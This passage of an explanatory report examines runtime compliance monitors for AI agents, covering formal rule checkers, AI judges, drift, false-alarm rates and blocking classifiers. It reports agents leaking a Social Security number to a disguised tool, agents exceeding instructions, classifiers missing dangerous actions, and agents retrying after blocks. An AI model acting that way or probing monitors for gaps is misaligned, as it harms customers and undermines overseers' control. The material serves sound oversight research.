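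Two simpler filters that checked each message or call separately did badly. A filter that blocked sensitive kinds of data stopped 98% of FinAssist's ordinary dialogues, because a bank needs a customer's identity number. Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data, raised no false alarms on FinAssist but let through every consent violation, because it keeps no record of who has consented. C-Trace let through no violations on any of the four agents and raised no false alarms.

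That perfect score assumes that every piece of data is labeled correctly. Kahani and colleagues present it as a test of the rules' logic, not as a guarantee for real use. When they removed 10% of the labels at random, C-Trace missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the duty. It missed up to 33% with 25% of labels removed, and up to 60% with 50% removed. When they added wrong labels at a rate of 10%, false alarms rose to as much as 16% for the shop assistant. FinAssist still had none, probably because its policy allows it to use most of the kinds of data in the test.

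The rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event to run on an ordinary laptop, compared with tens to hundreds of milliseconds for a single call to a model or tool. A better extractor could take much longer than the rules.

The researchers also wrote the conditions in two other rule languages and compared verdicts on hundreds of recorded dialogues. All the versions agreed, which shows that the program matches the formulas but leaves open whether the formulas match the law. To partly test that, they gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles and 251 dialogues that contained violations by their own definition. The model agreed in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% for consent, and lawyers might also disagree about when a company needs consent. Kahani and colleagues describe their conditions as "one reasonable reading" of the GDPR.

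### AudAgent, a monitor for privacy policies

For C-Trace, someone has to write the policy in a formal language. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) automates that step for published privacy policies. Its tool, AudAgent, gives the policy to four language models (Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek). Each model lists the types of data the company collects and, for each type, how the company collects it, why it uses it, who else receives it and how long it keeps it. AudAgent adds an item to the formal policy if at least three models found it.

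The vote should reduce errors. Suppose each model judges an item correctly 80% of the time, the models err independently, and the item was as likely as not to belong in the policy. If three models vote for it and one against, the chance that it belongs there is

(0.8³ × 0.2) ÷ (0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.2³ × 0.8) ≈ 94%.

The real figure is probably lower, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Zheng and colleagues tried the method on the privacy policies of four AI companies, and the models agreed on most but not all items. For example, Claude found 20 types of data in the policy for Google's Gemini, but only 12 received enough votes. The test measured only how well the models agreed with each other and did not check whether a lawyer would agree with them.

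While an agent runs, AudAgent uses Presidio to find personal data in the text that passes between the user, the agent and its tools. Privacy policies often use broad terms, so AudAgent has a hierarchy of terms that it uses to classify an email address, for instance, as "contact information". Each type of data has its own state machine. The one for email addresses can move from "collected" to "processed" to "disclosed", but only if each move meets the conditions in the policy, and a timer tracks how long the agent has kept the address. If an event fits no permitted move, AudAgent reports a violation and can also block the action.

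A company's own policy may be too weak a standard. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked four agents, each running on a different company's model, to handle a US Social Security number. All four refused to send it to a web search tool. When the researchers disguised that tool as one for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. None of the four companies' privacy policies explicitly protected Social Security numbers, so the researchers added their own rule forbidding agents to collect or disclose them. AudAgent then blocked every attempt.

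AudAgent's weak point is again the labelling. On 100 prompts from one public collection, it found 75% of the personal data, and 86% of its labels were right. On 100 samples from a harder collection, it found 52%, and 64% of its labels were right. Kahani and colleagues call a 10% loss of labels realistic, but the extractor in their tests was a simple stand-in for Presidio. AudAgent used Presidio itself and missed 25% of the personal data in the first collection and 48% in the second. Judging by its own tests, C-Trace could miss a third or more of some kinds of violation if it lost labels at those rates. Banks might do better because application forms put names and numbers in fixed fields, though letters and chat messages don't.

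In timing tests with three of the models, AudAgent took almost four seconds to start up, then added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to tasks that took two to four seconds.

### Where formal rules stop

C-Trace and AudAgent check duties that their designers could express as conditions on events. Many legal duties are hard to express this way. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) notes that engineers can't easily turn every GDPR obligation into a technical check.

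In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) examined the 84 clauses of HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, that govern when an organisation may send out health information. They separated objective conditions, which a program can decide from a log, from subjective ones, which need a person. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a death it believes to be suspicious, but a program can't determine from a log what the hospital believes. They estimated that a program could decide every condition in only 17 of the 84 clauses, or 20%, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

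A single sentence in a rule can contain both a part that a program can check and a part that it can't. Garg and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a records department to answer a patient's request at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at most. A program can count the days, but they write that "feasibility" cannot be defined mechanically. Their method therefore checks what it can and returns the rest as a list of open questions for a person to answer. An AI judge could now attempt some of these questions.

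Rules about the order of events also miss harm that depends on what a text means. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records in which many of the unsafe cases involve misinformation, bad advice or leaked private details. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging records at random.

Words such as "fair", "necessary" and "appropriate" are even harder to turn into checks, because people disagree about what they require. The usual solution is a proxy, a measurable condition that stands in for the duty. C-Trace, for example, treats data as "necessary" if it is on a list the company wrote. If the invented bank put applicants' religion on that list, C-Trace would let the bank's agents collect it.

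AudAgent has a similar weakness. Privacy policies describe purposes so vaguely that Zheng and colleagues reduced them to two labels, relevant and irrelevant. Data counts as relevant if it appears again in the task, such as in a tool call. An agent that collects a date of birth it doesn't need could therefore make it "relevant" by passing it to another tool, which would worsen the privacy problem. Zheng and colleagues also judged some policy clauses too vague to turn into rules, such as OpenAI's statement that it considers "a number of factors" when it decides how long to keep data.

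An agent can satisfy a proxy for fairness and still break the duty to be fair. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two countries, and 20 applicants from the first and 60 from the second use forged documents. An agent that refuses exactly those applicants refuses 2% of one group and 6% of the other, so it fails a test that requires equal refusal rates. An agent that refuses 40 people from each country passes the test, but it turns away at least 20 honest people from the first country and accepts at least 20 forgers from the second.

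Even the identity check relies on a proxy. A criminal who uses someone else's genuine passport may get a "pass", and the log then satisfies the formula even though the bank doesn't know who its customer is.

### The case for computational compliance

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that companies will have to automate compliance. AI systems can contain dozens of models from different suppliers, and developers change them so often that manual assessments soon go out of date. They also point to cost, citing an estimate that complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system.

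One proposal is a loop of two programs. The Inspector examines the AI system, including its models, training data, documents and logs, and reports any violation in enough detail for somebody to fix it. The Mechanic then tries to fix it, for example by removing faulty training data or retraining a model. The Inspector checks the result, and the loop repeats until the Inspector finds no violation. If the loop never ends, the overall program could shut the AI system down. A regulator or an outside auditor could run the Inspector while the company runs the Mechanic.

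This is a research plan rather than a working system. Marino and Lane also propose testing it on a set of AI systems that human experts would label as compliant or not, but they haven't built that set. They acknowledge that some requirements of the AI Act depend on solving open technical problems, and that experts haven't agreed on how to measure concepts such as bias. They write that real "grey areas" in compliance would threaten the value of the whole approach.

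The argument that manual checking is too slow is strong for duties with a clear condition. No human team could compare 10,000 account openings a day with the identity-check log as reliably as a short program does. But slow manual checking doesn't mean a program can decide whether a refusal was fair, and experts who can't agree on that couldn't label the cases needed to test the program.

The loop could also make the problem with proxies worse. A monitor that only raises alerts leaves the response to people, while the Mechanic keeps changing the system until the Inspector approves. If the test of fairness is equal refusal rates, the Mechanic could pass it by refusing more honest applicants from the first country. Marino and Lane recognise that a poor Inspector may approve inadequate repairs, and they want a well-tested one to judge the results. To judge fairness, that Inspector would need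 an agreed measure, which experts still lack. The bank could reasonably let a Mechanic switch its identity check back on after a faulty update, but letting one rewrite the rules for refusing applicants would be much riskier.

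## How reliable is an AI model as a judge of compliance?

An AI judge can attempt questions that formal rules leave open, such as whether a letter identifies an applicant without naming her. It also makes errors, and these can change when a supplier updates the model. How useful its verdicts are to the bank depends on how often it errs and how rare violations are.

### How an AI judge works

The judge receives a single prompt that contains the rule, the record and instructions on how to answer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from a study of test cases for customer-service agents. The prompt assigns the model the role of auditor and supplies a description of the case, the relevant database rows and a policy document in which every rule has an identifier. The model must reply with only the identifiers of the rules that the case breaks. Other judges return a yes-or-no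 verdict, a score or a written reason. The monitor's software then turns the answer into an action, such as an alert for any score below 3 out of 5.

To check an outgoing message against the bank's ban on sending personal data outside, the prompt could contain the rule, the message, its recipient and an instruction to quote any passage that identifies an applicant. A capable judge could quote the sentence about the widow above the bakery, which a rule-based check would miss.

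An AI judge that processes the meaning of the text can also raise fewer false alarms than a check for fixed patterns. *StepShield* (2026) compared the two on records of AI agents, 8.1% of which contained rogue behaviour. The pattern check flagged 86% of the rogue records but also 78% of the harmless ones. The AI judge flagged 95.4% of the rogue records and 5.6% of the harmless ones.

The judge still can't use facts that are missing from its prompt. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper to the agent but break a company's policy because of a fact recorded elsewhere. At the bank, an agent might email an applicant's file to a colleague who moved to an outside contractor last week. The message looks harmless, and only the staff directory records the move. Wu and Gong's remedy is a checker that compares each proposed action with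 a map of the organisation's data.

### What the judge reads and what it has to check

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much the prompt matters. A program generated correct records of a refund desk's work, then changed one step in some of them, so the right answer for each record was known without human labelling. The test set had 100 correct records and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. One fault was issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, which resembles opening an account without an identity check.

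The main judge was Qwen2.5, a mid-sized open model with 14 billion parameters. When it read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it could not detect four types of fault, because they left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct versions of the same records, where it read the same text, equally often.

A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. In the same study, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 297 of the 300 faulty records but also all 100 correct ones.

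When the 14-billion-parameter model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of the correct records. The instruction also mattered. When the model received all the steps but was told to judge the reply, it still caught every refund that skipped the check, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

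The step-checking judge had a different weakness. In 50 records, the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise to its reply. The judge caught one wording of the promise in all 8 records that used it, but caught the other three wordings in only 1 of 42. In one of these records, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the record. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure.

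The bank would not need an AI judge to catch the skipped eligibility check. Mohammadi's rule-based program caught all 50 cases, with no false alarms on the correct records. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives a stronger reason to prefer rules where they are possible. Its rule-based checks found 27 safety violations in more than 2,000 agent records by examining the arguments of tool calls. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed 12 of the 27, although it had the full transcripts and the source code of the checks. When the server's audit logs were added to its prompt, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms.

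### How judges score on agent records

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of judges on rules like the bank's. It contains 318 conversations between simulated customers and service agents: 85 with an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance. The average conversation has 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. The judge reads the company's guidelines and decides which one applies to each of the agent's turns and whether the agent broke it.

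Yang and colleagues determined the correct answers without human experts. They secretly replaced about 30% of the steps in the agent's workflow, and sometimes one other rule, with incorrect versions. They counted a violation wherever the agent followed an incorrect version, and had other AI models check that it had done so. They also searched for violations that an AI judge had missed, so the test is harder than a random sample of mistakes would be.

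| Judge | Violations flagged | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B, after special training | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The ranges cover the three industries. The last column makes the judges look less reliable than they are, because small errors add up over a conversation. A judge that is right on 95% of turns, with independent errors, would get all 16 or 17 turns right only about 43% of the time. The judge must also name the correct guideline, and GPT-5's most common error was choosing the wrong one. In one case, GPT-5 correctly found no violation in a polite goodbye but applied the rule on transferring callers instead of the one on ending calls.

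Other errors would matter more to the bank. Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand and found it too strict with compliant turns, demanding exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. It was also too lenient with violations. For example, it accepted an agent that kept talking to a customer instead of transferring the call, because the two actions seemed similar.

Before special training, the small model in the last row of the table flagged only 26–32% of violations. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 examples from the airline domain alone, and it then did nearly as well in healthcare and insurance. A bank with enough labelled cases might get more from training a small judge than from renting a large one.

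*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the answers of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 with human labels on 200 records of coding agents. Three annotators labelled each record, and the majority decided. The models agreed well with the humans on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read the required files. They did badly on whether the agent had followed its instructions as a whole, because this required them to track every action through a long log. The bank could reduce this problem by splitting a broad question about an application into several narrow ones.

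### Judging compliance with a law

Legislation is usually less specific than company guidelines. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can assess compliance with the EU's AI Act. They used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or hiring. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act, including those on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

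Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, set the answers. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The experts disagreed most about an excerpt on a credit-scoring system, which one rated 1 and the other two rated 5.

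Ten models then rated the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared the models' scores with the experts' median. Agreement on Cohen's weighted kappa, a similar scale, ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's score was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This doesn't show that Gemini judges better than a lawyer, because the two scales use different formulas and a median of three smooths out individual experts' quirks.

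Some models were lenient. For example, o3 mini scored 54% of excerpts above the experts' median and less than 2% below it. Marino and Lane consider wrongly passing a system worse than wrongly failing one, because nobody repairs a system that has passed. Instructing GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but worsened its agreement with the experts on every other measure.

The results apply to documents that a company writes about its own system. They don't show how well a model could judge the system's event log, which is longer and lacks explanations. A company could also tailor its documents to get a favorable judgment.

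### Compliance as a continuous score

Dussert proposes that an organisation calculate compliance continuously from its AI system's actual outputs. Her software, govllm, gives each output a score between 0 and 1 on several criteria, such as data privacy and human oversight. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

total = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …

Suppose the bank gives privacy a weight of 0.5, human oversight 0.3 and transparency 0.2, and a letter scores 0.2, 1 and 1. The weighted total is 0.6, which looks acceptable even though the letter reveals an applicant's details. Dussert therefore adds a minimum for each criterion. A model that falls below any minimum receives no more work of that kind, whatever its total. If a model's scores decline over time, the software suspends it until someone examines it.

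Dussert's second idea is to send a case to a person when the judges' scores differ widely, because the disagreement may mean that the law is unclear. Other systems usually take a majority vote or an average. The experts' scores of 1, 5 and 5 in AIReg-Bench support her approach, since a vote would have hidden a real dispute.

Dussert's data can't show whether real-time AI compliance monitoring works. She tested four small open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on 49 cases covering five criteria. For each case, the models answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response admits its limitations. Dussert based the correct answers on violations described by bodies such as France's data-protection and cybersecurity authorities, but experts have not yet confirmed her answers. The models' agreement with those answers, averaged over three question orders, ranged from 51.5% for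 Mistral 7B to 69.1% for Phi-4 Mini. Changing the question order lowered Phi-4 Mini's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%.

With judges this weak, many disagreements probably come from plain errors and provide little evidence about the law. Dussert has not compared the disputed cases with those that lawyers find unclear. Her software also normally assigns each criterion to a single judge, so disagreement appears only if the operator has several judges score the same case in a separate module.

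Agreement between judges is weak evidence that their verdict is correct. Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter model three times on each record and took a majority vote, which tripled the cost without improving detection. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and all three runs missed 32 of those 42. Judges built on different models may fail together less often, but they can still share errors with each other and with the agents they check.

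Dussert got a better result by choosing the best judge for each criterion. That panel reached 72.6%, compared with 61.8% for the average of all four judges. But she chose the judges using the same 49 cases on which she scored the panel, so part of the gain may be luck.

Her tests also show why a bank should be careful with the judge's written reasons. Some judges correctly described a violation in the reason and then answered "compliant". Mistral 7B's reasons supported its scores 93% of the time, but its answers were right only about as often as a coin toss.

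### How verdicts drift

A judge's verdicts can change even when the agents it checks stay the same. The bank might reword the prompt, the supplier might replace the model, or the agents might start handling a new kind of document. Mohammadi found that even updating the software that runs the model can change the verdicts. With the same model and an equivalent prompt, the judge that read only replies gave the same verdict on 289 of 400 records after the update. The judge that checked every step gave the same verdict on 392 of 400.

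Switching to a new version of a model can change its verdicts much more than changing the prompt does. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models decide whether to accept research papers. Under one prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 21%. When told that about 30% of submissions should pass, they accepted 92% and 12%. Changes to the prompt moved a single model's acceptance rate by up to 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two versions ranged from 43 to 79 points.

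Updating a judge model can make it stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five model updates in essay marking, and all five changed how severe the judge was. The updates from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and from 4.5 to 4.6 moved severity in opposite directions.

After an update, a judge can also stop working while appearing to run normally. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the old and new versions of three open models the same research proposals to score. Mistral Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of them. It still wrote a reason that fitted each proposal, and it still worked on computer code. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores. If the bank's judge started rating every letter "compliant" in this way, the alerts would stop and the bank might take that as a sign that its letters were compliant.

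An operator can detect drift by keeping a fixed set of old cases with verdicts from human experts and having the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Since the cases stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) called these cases anchors and tested the method on the quality of chatbot answers. The anchors revealed a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the method identified the judge, not the chatbot, as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs.

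A common test that compares recent scores with earlier ones has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so the total chance of a false alarm grows if the software repeats the test after every new score. In Li's data, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the periods when nothing had changed. Li's method keeps the total chance below a fixed limit, however often somebody checks the result.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before a new judge takes over. If the new judge gives nearly every case the same score, the bank should not use it. If it ranks the cases differently than the old judge did, the bank has to score the old cases again. If it is only uniformly stricter or more lenient, the bank can adjust the threshold. The test cases should resemble those the judge will normally score, since one model in their study looked much stricter on specially constructed examples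 than on ordinary proposals.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a stable judge with good scores can produce mostly false alerts if violations are rare. Suppose 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily cases contain a violation, and the judge detects 90% of violations. It flags 9 and misses 1. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 compliant cases.

| | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
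|---|---|---|
| True alerts per day | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts per day | about 100 | about 10 |
| Missed violations per day | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 47% |

Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, here 9 ÷ 109, or about 8%. Catching all 10 violations would raise it to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 47%.

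This problem is often hard to see in published scores because test sets contain a much higher share of violations than real work does. The AI judge in *StepShield* had a precision of 60% when 8.1% of records were rogue. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be below 2% at the bank, where 0.1% of cases contain a violation. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls a monitor informative if it misses at most a quarter of violations and has a precision of at least 70% when 8% of cases are violations. A monitor that barely met that standard would have about 3% precision at the bank.

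*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar fall. Given random pairs of one attack and one harmless record, one detector gave the attack the higher risk score 88% of the time. But when 2% of records were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. At the bank's rate of 0.1%, the calculated share is 0.4%, or about 250 alerts for each real attack. The problem also occurs outside agent monitoring. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that look for false citations, only 4% of GPT-5.1's alerts would be right if 2% of citations were false.

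A low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct records, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At the bank, a 3.6% rate would mean about 360 false alerts a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,700 compliant cases with no false alarms.

The bank can improve precision by sending the judge fewer cases. Suppose a rule-based check selects only the 500 of the day's cases that involve a message to an outside address, and these include all 10 violations. The judge then raises 9 true alerts and about 5 false ones, a precision of 65%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining harmless cases look more like violations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found that detectors flagged harmless cases like these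 more often than ordinary ones. If the false-alarm rate among the 500 were 5%, precision would be about 27%.

Low precision matters less for failures that repeat. If a faulty update made the agents commit 100 more violations a day, daily alerts would rise from about 109 to about 198. Random variation would normally change the daily count by only about 10, so the bank would notice the jump even without knowing which alerts were true. It would then need its anchor cases to check that the agents, not the judge, had changed.

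A single serious failure causes no such jump. If one case in 300,000 contains a catastrophic violation, the bank can expect about one a month. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the judge would raise about 300 false alerts for each such case, and it would still miss one in ten of these violations. Employees who must review all the alerts may stop reading them carefully. If the judge blocked cases automatically, it would hold up about 300 compliant cases to stop one violation. For failures this rare and serious, the bank should use a rule-based block wherever it can state the forbidden result exactly. Where it can't, a person should approve every case in which that failure could occur, whether or not the judge raises an alert.

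## How quickly must a failure be caught, and who acts on it?

Harm from a failure can continue until a response takes effect. Before that can happen, the monitor has to detect the failure, someone has to find out what the alert means, and someone with authority has to choose a response.

Suppose the invented bank's identity check stops working at 2 a.m., while the agents go on opening about seven accounts a minute (all figures illustrative):

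| Stage | Time | Accounts opened without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the monitor raises an alert | 30 seconds | 3 or 4 |
| Review: a night-shift employee confirms that the check is down | 15 minutes | 104 |
| Decision: the employee reaches a manager who may halt the agents | 10 minutes | 69 |
| Action: an engineer halts them | 5 minutes | 35 |

The total is about 212 accounts. Raising the alert after 5 seconds instead of 30 would reduce it by only 3. Allowing the night-shift employee to halt the agents without calling a manager would reduce it by 69, and a program that halted them automatically would leave only the first three or four.

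### How long a silent failure lasts

Detection takes up most of the time when checks are rare and the failure gives no sign of itself. Reliability engineers have a formula for this, developed for equipment such as emergency valves, which can be broken for months before anyone needs them. If a control fails silently at an average rate λ and someone checks it every T, then the share of time it is broken without anyone knowing is approximately

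```
λT / 2
```

In their lecture slides on safety systems, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand derive the formula from the chance that a control has failed by time t after its last check. That chance is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. It rises from zero just after one check to about λT just before the next, so it averages about λT/2.

If the bank's identity check fails once in five years, λ is 0.2 per year:

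| Time between checks | Share of time broken and undetected | Average delay before a check finds the failure | Accounts opened during that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 6 months | 1.8 million |
| One month | 0.8% | 15 days | 150,000 |
| One day | 0.03% | 12 hours | 5,000 |
| One hour | 0.001% | 30 minutes | 208 |

These figures assume that every check detects every kind of failure. If a continuous check detects only 90% of failures, the rest go undetected until a yearly audit. For example, the check might confirm that the identity service is on without detecting that it now passes everyone. The missed failures occur 0.02 times a year and last half a year on average, so they leave the control broken for 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, of the time. Running the continuous check every second instead of every hour would not change that 1%. Detecting 95% of failures would halve it, as would an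 audit every six months.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, shows the same limit for an emergency valve, using invented failure rates. Engineers can test the valve fully only when the plant shuts down, once every four years. With that test alone, the valve is unable to do its job 3.2% of the time on average. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds a stuck valve but not a leaking one, reduces this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%.

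The formula depends on several assumptions, and some of them fit the bank badly:

- **Failures happen at a constant rate.** Software often fails when someone changes it. If the bank updates its software the day after each monthly check, a failure caused by the update lasts almost a month, not 15 days. The bank should therefore run a check after every change as well as on a schedule.
- **λT is small.** For one failure in five years and a yearly check, the exact answer is 9.4%, close to the approximate 10%. For a control that fails every month and gets a yearly check, the formula gives 600%, which is meaningless.
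- **Each repair makes the control as good as new and takes little time.** Otherwise, Lundteigen and Rausand add λ multiplied by the average repair time. A repair that takes a week adds about 0.4% at the bank, hundreds of times more than an hourly check leaves undetected. They add nothing if the equipment is in a safe state during the repair, which for the bank would mean opening no accounts until the identity check works again.
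- **People rarely need the control.** HSE limits the formula to systems needed at most once a year, because a test can then find the fault before an emergency does. The bank uses its identity check 10,000 times a day, so the first applicant after a failure already gets through. The formula still gives the share of time the check is broken, but it doesn't give the chance of avoiding harm.

### Blocking, alerting and later review

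For a control in constant use, only a monitor that blocks can prevent the first violation. But it also interrupts compliant work. The bank's AI judge flags 9 of the 10 daily violations and about 100 compliant cases. The effect depends on what happens next:

| Response | Harm prevented | Work interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Block before the action | All 9 flagged violations | About 100 compliant cases stop, and every case waits for the verdict |
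| Alert within seconds | Repetitions of the failure, and any harm that staff can still undo | None, until someone decides to stop the agents |
| Review some hours later | Later repetitions, and the smaller amount of harm that staff can still undo | None during the day |

None of the three prevents the violation that the judge missed.

The choice therefore depends partly on whether the bank can undo the action. It can freeze an account an agent opened wrongly, but it can't recall an email containing an applicant's passport number. Blocking therefore suits outgoing messages, even if it delays some harmless ones. A doubtful risk rating can go to an employee as an alert, as long as the account stays frozen until the employee has reviewed the rating. The identity rule doesn't involve this trade-off, because a short program can check it almost instantly, with few false alarms if the logs are accurate.

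According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, assigns each a category and a severity, and alerts staff. A harmful step at the start of a three-hour interaction could therefore go unnoticed for three and a half hours. OpenAI hopes that shorter delays will eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a blocking monitor called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the monitor limits interruption by checking only some actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can reverse. An AI classifier checks all other actions, including commands that delete files or send data elsewhere, before they run.

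Unlike an ordinary program, a blocked agent can try something else. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually adds one attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is available, it ends the session.

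The limit on attempts matters because an agent that keeps trying may eventually get past a monitor that misses some violations. In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. If its errors were independent, an agent that kept trying dangerous variants would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting one through within three attempts. Most blocked agents probably look for a safer way, but the bank would still want a person to see repeated blocks.

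### Two-stage checking

Checking everything before it happens takes time and computing power. A common way to reduce both is to run a cheap check on every case and a costly one only on the cases that the cheap check flags. The average cost per case is then

```
cost of cheap check + (share flagged × cost of costly check)
```

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which used a quick test to discard most negative examples.

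Anthropic uses two-stage checking in its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new version would increase it by roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

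Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain where the saving came from. They first replaced the old pair of classifiers, which read questions and answers separately, with a single one that read each answer together with its question. This made attacks harder but used half as much compute again. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used about a third as much compute and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the two together used 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the smaller classifier accounted for more than three-quarters of that.

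Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the first check by using a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that a language model computes at every step as it writes, and it is trained to indicate harmful content. Since the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the compute used fell from 43% to about 5.5% of what running that classifier on everything would take. This matches the eightfold reduction they report.

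| System | Computing cost, compared with the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 19 |
| One classifier for questions and answers together | 150% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5 |

The two stages account for only part of the saving, because the researchers also used newer models and more efficient software. The last figure in the table suggests that the saving didn't weaken the system much, but it is based on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts, so it doesn't prove that the most efficient system is also the strongest. In a month of ordinary traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

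The bank could not easily get the cost down to 1%, because its rules cover more than one kind of forbidden content and, if it rents its language model, it probably can't read the internal numbers that a probe needs. It could use a rule-based check or a small classifier instead, at a higher cost. If that check costs a tenth as much as the AI judge and sends the judge 5% of cases, the total is 15% of the cost of judging everything. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using work by its Astra model outside the company, and that OpenAI described the computing cost as significant.

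Two-stage checking can also miss more violations, because the second check only receives cases that the first one flags. If the first check flags 95% of violations and the second confirms 90% of those, the detection rate is 85.5%. The operator can set the first check to flag more cases, but the second then has more to process. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a pipeline that passes a case to the next stage when its score is close to the dividing line. Widening the band around that line from 0.05 to 0.15 hardly changed accuracy on most of the data. But for toxic language, it sent most cases to the slowest stage and raised the processing time from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

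Auto mode illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and misses. It uses two checks. One uses little compute, answers only yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt. The other runs on the same model but uses more compute because it reasons in writing before answering. On 10,000 harmless actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first check alone would have blocked 850, and the two together blocked about 40. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two together could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 30%.

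In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. An AI judge at the bank could make a similar mistake if a customer wrote "please do whatever is needed to open my account".

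Some companies reduce waiting time by sending an answer before a slow check has finished. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes does this with a slower model that reasons about the company's safety policy. The check can then raise an alert but can't block the answer, so the company needs someone to respond.

### Knight Capital

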